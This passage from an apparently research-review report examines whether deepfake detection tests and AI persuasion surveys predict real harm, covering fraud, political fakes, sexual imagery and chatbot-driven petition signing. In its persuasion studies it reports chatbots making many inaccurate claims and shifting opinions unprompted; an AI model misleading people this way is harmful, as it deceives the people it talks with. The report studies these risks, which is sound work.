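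Such selection makes a test a poor estimate of how well people would spot typical AI output, but it may better estimate how they would do against a careful attacker, who can also generate many versions and keep the best. Results also depend on who takes the test. Accuracy on the portraits fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties, so a test on students would be a poor guide to fraud against pensioners.

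The evidence on voices is older. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested audio from tools then available to the public, and participants classified 53.7% of the clips correctly. They did slightly better in languages they spoke fluently (55.3%) than in foreign ones (52.3%).

### How a test differs from a feed or a phone call

Unlike people scrolling through a feed or answering the phone, people taking a detection test know that some items are fake. They also typically see about as many fakes as real items, pay attention to each one, have no caption or sender to check, and lose nothing if they are wrong.

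*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that varied the content warning among 1,093 people in the UK. One group watched five real clips of the actor Tom Cruise, and another watched four real clips and a high-quality deepfake. When the researchers asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes, so the deepfake made no detectable difference.

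A third group saw the same clips as the second, but with a warning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and nothing else, compared with the 20% expected from picking one clip at random. Nearly half selected more than one video. The warning led many people to suspect real clips but did not enable most of them to find the fake. These results come from one deepfake with harmless content, and a cruder fake might have stood out even without a warning.

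In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a general warning that deepfakes exist did not change whether people thought the video they watched was fake, but a warning about that particular video did. Being tested also makes people suspicious, though the suspicion may not last. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) at first called 63% of images fake, but this bias shrank after a few images.

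The share of fakes affects people's answers too. *You shall not pass* reports an experiment on checking identity documents in which participants made more errors on whichever kind of item was rarer, matches or mismatches. The rarer kind made up 20% of the items, but probably fewer than 1% of real travellers carry a fake ID, so the researchers expect real screeners to make more errors than the participants did.

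Cooke and colleagues tried to make a test resemble an online platform. Their 1,276 participants scrolled through typical online content. The researchers reminded them during the test to browse at their usual speed, and did not tell them the share of fakes or whether their answers were right. Overall accuracy was 51.2%. Participants correctly classified 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1. The d′ is rough because, for clips with sound, participants also had to say whether the picture, the sound or both were synthetic.

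Cooke and colleagues suggest that the feed-like conditions lowered accuracy, since most earlier studies of audio and video had found higher accuracy. But they did not randomly assign some people to a conventional test with the same items, so the items could explain the difference. Their participants also knew the purpose of the study and had to judge every item, unlike people on a real platform. Cooke and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment by Josephs and colleagues, in which divided attention and limited viewing time made people worse at spotting fake videos.

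The simulated feed in *As Good as a Coin Toss* left out captions, comments, like counts and the chance to look up a source. In the journal version, the researchers say their results apply best where people have little context or don't think critically about what they see. In other settings, context may expose a fake that looks perfect. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan who withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person. Most experiments also test people alone, but online they can consult one another, as they do in the Reddit forum studied in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026).

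Fakes are also harder to detect outside the test because platforms often compress shared images, and people may photograph them from a screen. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people felt somewhat or very certain about 51.8% of their answers for original images, but only 38.3% after online transmission and 22.7% after re-digitisation. The effect of the tests' low stakes is less clear. Someone about to transfer money may look more carefully than a survey participant, but a fraudster will try to hurry them.

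### Software detectors on media in circulation

Software detectors usually give each item a score. Researchers summarise the scores with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Lee and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a free service that journalists, and later the public, used to check suspected fakes. Seven labellers traced original sources, consulted fact-checkers and looked for signs of manipulation. They discarded items they could not classify as real or fake.

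Chandra and colleagues then tested nine open-source detectors that had done very well on academic collections. The best video detector fell from an AUC of 0.96 to 0.63, and one audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43. They report average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the falls they list for individual video detectors average about 41%. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a 45% fall from a near-perfect score leaves a detector barely better than guessing.

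The best commercial products did better, with accuracies of 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio figure may be too high, because the labellers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. The collection is also harder to classify than the media in an ordinary feed, because users often uploaded items they could not judge themselves.

Some of the initial gap came from how researchers had set up the open-source detectors. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned a simple image detector more carefully and reached 81%, close to the best commercial product. But detectors also did poorly on other media found in circulation. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfake incidents.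 The best AUC among academic and government detectors was 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video, and paid tools generally did better than free ones.

Detectors can fail on fakes from new generators even before those fakes circulate. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a collection published in 2019. On DF26, whose fakes had never been on social media, their AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. Retraining one detector on clips from a single current generator raised its average AUC from 0.76 to 0.82, but using clips from a different generator lowered it to 0.72. Sharing can make fakes even harder to detect. When Liang and colleagues simulated sharing on social media, the share of fakes caught by five versions of specially trained detectors fell from 46.0% to 1.4%.

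People sometimes handle these changes better than software does. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. Half the participants judged videos from DF40, a standard benchmark, and the other half judged videos that volunteers had recorded at home, often on phones, during everyday activities such as drinking coffee. Half the videos in each set were face-swap fakes.

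| | Individual people | Individual detectors | People combined | Detectors combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF40 | 0.743 | 0.610 | 0.890 | 0.869 |
| Everyday videos | 0.784 | 0.537 | 0.928 | 0.607 |

The individual figures are average accuracies, so the best detectors scored above 0.610 on the benchmark, but nearly all were close to guessing on the everyday videos. People's accuracy of 0.784 was for face swaps made with public tools and may not hold for fully generated video, where the DF26 participants did much worse. Combining people's judgments improved their accuracy a great deal on both sets, which suggests that testing people individually understates what a group can do.

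When people's combined judgments were confidently wrong, they had mostly accepted fakes, while the software's confident errors were rejections of real videos. The two groups never made a confident error on the same video. Other evidence gives less support to the idea that software will catch what people miss. Liang and colleagues found 633 fakes that had fooled all five of their reviewers, and on these, seven conventional detectors had an average AUC of 0.475, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

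General-purpose AI models may change how software compares with people. On the portraits used by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, while adults in their twenties scored 88.5%. But scores across the 19 models tested ranged from 58.3% to 92.8%, and changing the labelled examples at the start of the task altered at least one answer for about a quarter of the images. The portraits were also clean files from two known image generators and had not passed through a platform.

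### When fakes are rare

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Lewis and colleagues give the formula for the chance that an item is fake once someone has called it fake. If π is the share of fakes among all items, then:

*correct alarms = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]*

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If half of 10,000 items are fake, it flags 4,500 fakes and 500 real items, so 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 100 of the 10,000 are fake, the same detector flags 90 fakes and 990 real items, so about 8% of its alarms are correct.

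The same calculation can be applied to the test results above, if error rates stay the same when fakes become rarer.

| | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Correct alarms, half fake | Correct alarms, 1% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| People, DF26 videos | 52.6% | 24.0% | 69% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5, portraits | 100% | 22.7% | 81% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, portraits | 87.1% | 1.5% | 98% | 37% |

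GPT-5.6 Sol misses more fakes than Claude Fable 5 but would be far more useful where fakes are rare, because it seldom flags a real photograph. However, its 1.5% false-alarm rate comes from one error on 66 real photographs, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. If so, only about a tenth of the photographs it flagged in such a setting would be fake.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fakes. The detector in the worked example has a d′ of about 2.6. If 1% of items are fake, raising its threshold until half its alarms are correct would cut the share of fakes it catches from 90% to about 50%.

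Small test sets make it hard to know whether a detector's false alarm rate is low enough. If 1% of items are fake and a detector catches 90% of them, at least half of its alarms are correct only if it flags no more than about 0.9% of real items. To show this with 95% confidence, a test needs roughly 330 real items and no false alarms. If one item in a thousand is fake, it needs about 3,300. DF26 contains 271 real clips, too few for either case.

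## When harm depends on a fake going undetected

A low detection rate points to greater harm only if a fake does less damage once people recognise it. How much less depends on the type of harm. Suppose that *H* is the average harm per viewer when nobody recognises a fake, *d* is the share of viewers who do recognise it, and *r* is the fraction of the harm that remains when they do. Then:

*harm per viewer = H × [1 − d × (1 − r)]*

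If a better generator cuts *d* from 60% to 20%, the share of viewers who miss the fake doubles from 40% to 80%. Harm also doubles if *r* is 0, because only those viewers contribute to it, but stays the same if *r* is 1. Detection tests estimate *d* but provide no information about *r*.

### Sexual images made without consent

The person shown in a fake sexual image usually knows it is fake, so her distress does not come from being deceived herself. Part of it may come from fear of what others will believe, but survivors cited in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) also described their experience as sexual abuse, sexual violence and sexual harassment. The taxonomy treats making such an image as a harm in itself, even if nobody shares it. This follows the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who describe the harm as exploiting a person's sexual identity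 for someone else's gratification. The maker of an image knows it is fake, so *d* is 100% if nobody else sees it.

Other viewers often know that the images are fake, too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a study in which 99% of the abuse on deepfake pornography sites targeted female entertainers. Visitors to such sites presumably know that what they are watching is fake. The title of *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), an analysis of non-consensual synthetic images on X, is worded as a request to the platform's chatbot. Anyone who sees a request like that above the resulting picture knows that the chatbot made the picture.

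In a survey by Flynn and colleagues, summarised in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 14.1% of respondents (864 people) had experienced abuse involving deepfakes or other digitally altered images. Of all respondents, 11.3% said someone had made such an image without their consent, 10.4% said someone had distributed one, and 10.1% said someone had threatened to. The survey counted abuse whether or not anyone believed the image was real, and its figures do not separate AI fakes from cruder edits. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) describes research on the creation of such images as limited, so *r* is hard to estimate.

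Realism probably matters most for threats, since a blackmailer has more power over someone whose family or employer would believe the image. But even a perfect detector would not lessen the invasion of privacy. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise concludes that identifying such content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm.

### The same false claim in video, sound and text

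The harm from a fake political scandal seems to depend more on people believing it. If realism causes the harm, a deepfake video should hurt a politician more than a headline making the same claim.

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* reports an experiment that Barari, Lucas and Munger ran in autumn 2020 with a representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Participants saw a simulated Facebook-like feed of real news about the Democratic primary. Some participants' feeds also contained an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an obvious impersonator. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw the video, 44% of those who heard the audio and 42% of those who read the text, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news,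 research finds*.

Realism made some difference. Nieman Lab reported that in an earlier version of the paper, the skit deceived 30% of viewers and the deepfake 47%. Viewers of the deepfake also rated Warren 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who saw no scandal. They rated her 2.9 points lower than people who read the text, but that difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the experiment does not rule out a modest advantage for video.

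In a second experiment, the same people tried to tell real news videos from fake ones. Only 21% identified a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about a tax plan, while 89% identified one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Lucas concludes that a fake becomes less credible as its content becomes more controversial. The fakes that are hardest to detect may therefore be the least able to cause a scandal.

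In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) compared fakes of different sophistication by showing 802 Austrians a Facebook post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a real clip with an accurate caption. The other three saw a post claiming that she welcomes only Christian refugees from Ukraine. One version put a false caption on the real clip, one spliced in sound from other interviews, and one was a deepfake made with an openly available app and a voice imitator. The table gives credibility in standard deviations below the real clip, and the other two measures on scales from 1 to 7.

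| | Loss of credibility | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Rating of her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clip | – | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| False caption | 0.26 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Crude edit | 0.31 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 0.63 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Although people trusted the deepfake least, it misled them and was the only version that significantly lowered their opinion of von der Leyen. The false caption was the most credible fake but had no significant effect on people's beliefs or their opinion of her. However, the belief question closely matched what the crude edit and the deepfake had her say, and three broader questions about EU politics and refugees showed no effect. The false caption may also have failed because the clip beneath it did not support the claim.

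Experiments disagree about whether video does more damage than text. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), Dan tested 2,085 people and found that fake videos of a scandal substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), with 443 participants, found that homemade deepfakes cut voting intention by up to 20% in some cases but were not consistently more damaging than text. Dan found the damage with crude edits as well as deepfakes, so watching a politician appear to do something disgraceful may be harmful even when the forgery is poor.

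According to an analysis in Tech Policy Press, most of the political deepfakes in an incident database were not meant to mislead viewers, and many were satire, advocacy or attempts to improve a candidate's image.

### What remains after a warning

In the three experiments of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky came closer to measuring *r* by telling viewers in advance that a video was fake. In the first two, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. They then rated whether he was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), where 0 meant "impossible to say". A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

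The second experiment had 275 participants and used both a deepfake and a real recording of an actor. The general warning was that deepfakes exist, and the specific warning was that this video was a deepfake. The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29.

| Warning | Deepfake: guilty? | Deepfake: fake? | Real video: guilty? | Real video: fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 2.18 | 0.33 |
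| General | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.97 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, or 37% as much. If *r* is 0.37, the better generator in the earlier example would increase harm by about 40% instead of doubling it. The general warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, without making people any more likely to think the video was fake. How much people rely on a video can therefore change even when their belief about whether it is fake does not.

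Some people did not believe the specific warning, but the videos still influenced those who did. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, 52 of the 75 who received the warning said they thought the video was fake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all 75, compared with −0.40 in the control group. More than half of the 52 cited the video's content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. Half of the 30 people who received the warning and thought the video was fake still relied on it.

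Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may have contributed to these results. Participants judging an invented man with almost no other evidence may treat even a fake confession as a clue to the story. Voters usually know more about a real politician, so the true *r* could be lower than 0.37. But warnings on real platforms are easier to overlook.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a deepfake video of a witness accusing a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. In both of their experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, a deepfake warning only partly removed the video's influence. Among people who got no warning, those who thought the video more likely to be fake gave only slightly lower guilt ratings. The correlation was −0.24 when the witness had a British accent and −0.10 when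 she had an Indian one, so suspicion accounted for about 6% and 1% of the variation in guilt ratings. Suspicion was measured with a single question, which is a noisy measure, so the true relationship may be stronger.

One comparison does support the proxy. Participants found the Indian-accented version less likely to be fake, and it produced slightly higher guilt ratings. But in the second experiment, the witness's reputation mattered more than the warning. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The second introduction lowered guilt ratings without changing how fake the video seemed. A detection test with anonymous faces would not measure this effect.

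### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes could also do harm without deceiving anyone, by making it easier to dismiss real evidence. Chesney and Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gets from falsely claiming that a true story is fake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments on whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a real scandal fake. The experiments ran between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Participants saw a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either did not respond or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

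When people read about the scandal, these claims raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively. In the first experiment, they reduced the share who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. In another experiment, the share who believed the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%.

The claims mostly failed when people watched the scandal on video. Two experiments tested both versions of the claim this way, and three of the four comparisons showed no significant gain in support. The exception came just after the November 2022 elections, when blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling around the election or greater awareness of deepfakes may explain this result. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen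 from 22% to 8% since the first experiment. Both experiments predate today's video generators, so the claim may have become more believable since.

It is also unclear how much of the dividend depends on fakes. In a separate experiment with text, claiming that the story was fake worked better than apologising, but not significantly better than simply denying it, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed.

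People also dismiss real videos without prompting from a politician. In the second experiment by Barari and colleagues, 50% of Republicans but 20% of Democrats accepted a real recording that embarrassed Barack Obama. An incorrect warning can also lead people to discount a real video. In the experiment with the fictional official, people rated his guilt at 1.29 when wrongly warned that the real video was a deepfake, compared with 2.18 without a warning. Detection tests measure how often people call real items fake, but a test with neutral clips will miss rejections that depend on whom the evidence hurts.

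### Fraud and identity checks

In impersonation fraud, *r* is close to 0, because an employee who realises that the finance chief on the screen is fake will not send the money. The best-known case is the theft from the engineering firm Arup in early 2024. According to Construction Management, an employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, inviting him to a video call about confidential transactions. The University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) recounts that he suspected phishing at first, but dismissed his doubts when the people on the call looked and sounded like his colleagues. He made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$26 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only when he spoke to head office.

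The deepfakes' realism helped deceive the victim, since the call removed the doubts that the message had raised. But police said the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). An unexpected question to any of the supposed colleagues might have exposed the fakes.

Such a question was less likely because the request seemed to come from a senior executive with other staff present, and its confidentiality gave the employee a reason not to discuss it elsewhere. Urgency is common in frauds of this kind, but the police did not mention it in the statements reported by Hong Kong Free Press. Payment procedures mattered too, because a call to head office before the first transfer would have revealed the fraud, however good the video was. Arup told Construction Briefing that the incident had not compromised any of its internal systems, which suggests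 that the thieves relied on persuading someone who could make payments.

A single case cannot show how much each factor contributed. Measuring this would take an experiment in which employees receive the same request with and without a video call, and with and without a rule that they must confirm payments separately. Under such a rule, a more realistic fake might make no difference to losses.

The detection rate works best as a proxy for harm when an attack fails unless the fake passes as real, as when a bank identifies customers by voice or a company compares an applicant's face with an identity document over video. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts with cloned voices and the bank's system rejects 98% of them, so 20 get through. If better cloning lowers the rejection rate to 90%, 100 get through. A drop of eight percentage points therefore lets through five times as many attempts, and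 successful frauds also rise fivefold if later safeguards stop the same share as before.

To predict harm, a detection test must use the system or staff that actually perform the check, and the fakes must arrive through the same phone line or camera. Students judging silent five-second clips are a poor substitute. The test should also allow for repeated attempts and for criminals who switch to an easier target. Under these conditions, detection difficulty is a good measure of the danger to identity checks, and a useful one for payment fraud wherever a familiar face or voice is enough to release money. It is a weak measure of the damage from political fakes, which also depends on the claim and the speaker, and it is almost useless for measuring the harm of sexual images made without consent.

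## Persuasion in surveys and whether it predicts action

Persuasion surveys, unlike detection tests, measure how much a political message persuades the people who see it. This is the "believe" half of the fifth link in the chain. The surveys are a good proxy for harm only if the messages that change survey answers also change what people do.

### How a survey measures persuasion

The largest study of AI persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. It involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and it followed the standard design:

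1. Participants rate how far they agree with statements of a political opinion, from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assign them to a chatbot with instructions to argue for that opinion, or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation.
3. Participants in the first group exchange between two and ten rounds of messages with the chatbot. In the *Science* study they averaged seven rounds and nine minutes.
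4. Everyone rates their agreement again.
5. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the other group's.

If the averages are 60 and 50, the effect is 10 points. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of people may have moved by 50. In either case, it is possible that nobody switched from opposing the policy to supporting it.

The control group matters because answers drift even without persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked Canadians how likely they were to vote. Supporters of Mark Carney who had answered 100% answered 1.2 points lower on average after a chatbot argued for him. Because they started at the top of the scale, their answers could only fall. In a before-and-after comparison, this drop would look like a failure of the chatbot, but a control group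 would show the same drift.

A simpler method is to ask people how persuasive they found a message. This needs no control group, but it is a weaker proxy for persuasion than a measured change in views. Someone who already agrees with a message may call it convincing without changing their view, and someone who dislikes being lobbied may call it feeble even though their view shifted by a few points. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment that measured both, first checking whether people had given up an economic misconception after talking with ChatGPT and then asking how persuasive it had been.

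People are also poor judges of what a persuader did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to raise money for charity by one method, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants rated it above professional fundraisers on all seven methods in the questionnaire, including emotional appeals and anticipated regret. The researchers suggest that the ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. In their political experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

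In some benchmarks, a language model plays the person to be persuaded. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), the same model using the same method persuaded 20% of the simulated people on one benchmark and between 78% and 99% on three others. This difference suggests that the score depends mostly on how researchers build and judge the simulated audience.

### How far conversations move opinions

The average chatbot in the *Science* study moved opinions by 9.4 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 41% further. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

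The study also tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. Ten times more computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points, and giving the model information about the participant added 0.4. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1. A developer that tests one model with one plain prompt may therefore underestimate how persuasive a determined propagandist could make it.

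The most effective prompt, which told models to use facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one that only told them to be as persuasive as possible. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. More claims also meant more false ones. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that models may make more false claims because they run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

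Lin and colleagues studied real elections by randomly assigning 2,306 Americans to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or one arguing for Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. On a 0 to 100 scale of preference between the two main candidates, the groups ended up 2.9 points apart in the US, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing in opposite directions, so these figures are not comparable with the 9.4 points in the *Science* study. Facts again mattered, as the gap shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland when the researchers told the chatbots not to use them.

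*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, notes that even the US effect is larger than the average effect of political advertising. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made some of them wary.

Vargiu and Nai also report that about a third of the US effect lasted a month. That figure comes from an association across individuals, the kind of evidence that misled cancer researchers. People whose preference had moved more just after the conversation also tended to show a larger change more than a month later, with a slope of 0.34. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up gave a similar estimate, 26% of the original effect, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues defend the first method by noting that only about eight minutes separated the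 first two ratings, which left little time for anything but the chatbot to cause a lasting change. Their defence is reasonable, but the evidence for persistence is weaker than the one-third figure suggests.

### Newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. It counted how many people supported the position that the chatbot or advertisement argued for, instead of averaging their ratings. On whether illegal immigrants should be allowed to pay the lower college fees reserved for a state's residents, four models raised support for that position by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a video advertisement of up to a minute raised it by 13.5. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using an older model, found no significant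 difference between AI and human persuasion.

In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The order was the same on both issues tested. The advantage of facts was less consistent. The prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, so a ranking of models by persuasiveness can change with the prompt.

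Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against skilled persuaders. In their first experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, were paid to research the issues for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Later, after the debaters had received extra coaching, the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one. These limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the AI lost its advantage over the debaters. The survey therefore partly measures how much text participants are willing to read.

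When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

| | Compared with | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* study | No persuasion | 9.4 points | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
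| *Nature* study, US | Opposing chatbot | 2.9 points | About a quarter to a third after more than a month |
| *Nature* study, Canada | Opposing chatbot | 10.0 points | – |
| *Nature* study, Poland | Opposing chatbot | 9.9 points | – |
| Comparison with experts | Neutral chat | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

A conversation with a model can shift people's survey answers even when the model hasn't been told to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people held spoken conversations with a model about whether something had gone too far or not far enough, and their opinions moved relative to a control group even without such instructions. The size of a shift therefore measures how much influence a conversation has, whether or not anyone is misusing the model.

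### From opinions to signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same conversations also change behaviour. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. A chatbot tried to persuade some participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the welfare of pigs, while a control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject such as recycling. Everyone then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted people as signing only if they opened the petition, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation running it and submitted the form.

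The first experiment, in September 2025, used five models. Talking with the persuasive chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. They also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of a bonus that ranged from 50 pence to £4. They were 11.3 points more likely to let the organisation keep money they had raised rather than redirect it to another charity. They worked slightly harder at a tedious clicking task that earned money for the cause, but this effect depended on a single petition about child poverty. In the second experiment, in March 2026, the increase in signing was 19.7 points.

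These results show that AI can change behaviour as well as opinions. To find out whether one predicts the other, the researchers tested whether the conditions that raised support for the petition most also raised signing most, much like the trial-level test in medicine. The first experiment had 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), and the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

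Part of the mismatch between attitudes and action arises because giving people facts was effective at changing their attitudes but not especially effective at getting them to sign. In the first experiment, prompts that told the model to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for other prompts. In the second, the same approach was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures. Across the 15 conditions, participants' ratings of how much they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on support (0.87) but only weakly with the effect on signing (−0.15).

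The strategies that produced the most signatures were letting the model combine all the techniques (23.7 points), helping people plan when and how to act (21.2) and leading them through increasingly specific commitments (20.6), compared with 16.2 for the facts strategy.

Another part of the explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Support rose mainly among those who had not already backed the petition, and signing rose mainly among those who had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilization. Suppose half of an audience supports a petition and half opposes it. Message A raises the opponents' average support from 20 to 40 out of 100, which is still too low for them to sign. Message B changes nobody's opinion but gets an extra 30% of the supporters to sign. A survey of the whole audience would show that A raised average support by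 10 points and B had no effect, yet B would add 15 signatures per 100 people and A would add none.

Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the US. Each chatbot changed candidate preference mostly among people who opposed the candidate it promoted, but it raised the stated likelihood of voting only among people who already supported that candidate, by a little over two points. In Canada, the chatbots had no significant overall effect on the stated likelihood of voting. The results on voting in both countries come from survey answers rather than voting records.

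### What the missing correlation can show

Attitudes and behaviour could still be related, because the petition experiments had too few conditions to estimate the correlation precisely. The standard formula gives a 95% interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The second interval includes 0.71, the correlation that Mitchell found between laboratory and field effects across psychology. Pooling the two experiments narrows the interval to about −0.37 to 0.51, which still includes moderate positive correlations.

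Random error in the estimated effects also pulls such correlations towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so chance alone could easily shift a signing effect by two points. This was less of a problem in the second experiment, which had about 1,000 people per strategy. Its test for differences in signing between the eight strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, compared with an average of 7 expected by chance. This suggests that roughly two-thirds of the variation in signing between strategies was real rather than due to chance. The second experiment's main limitation is that it compared only eight strategies.

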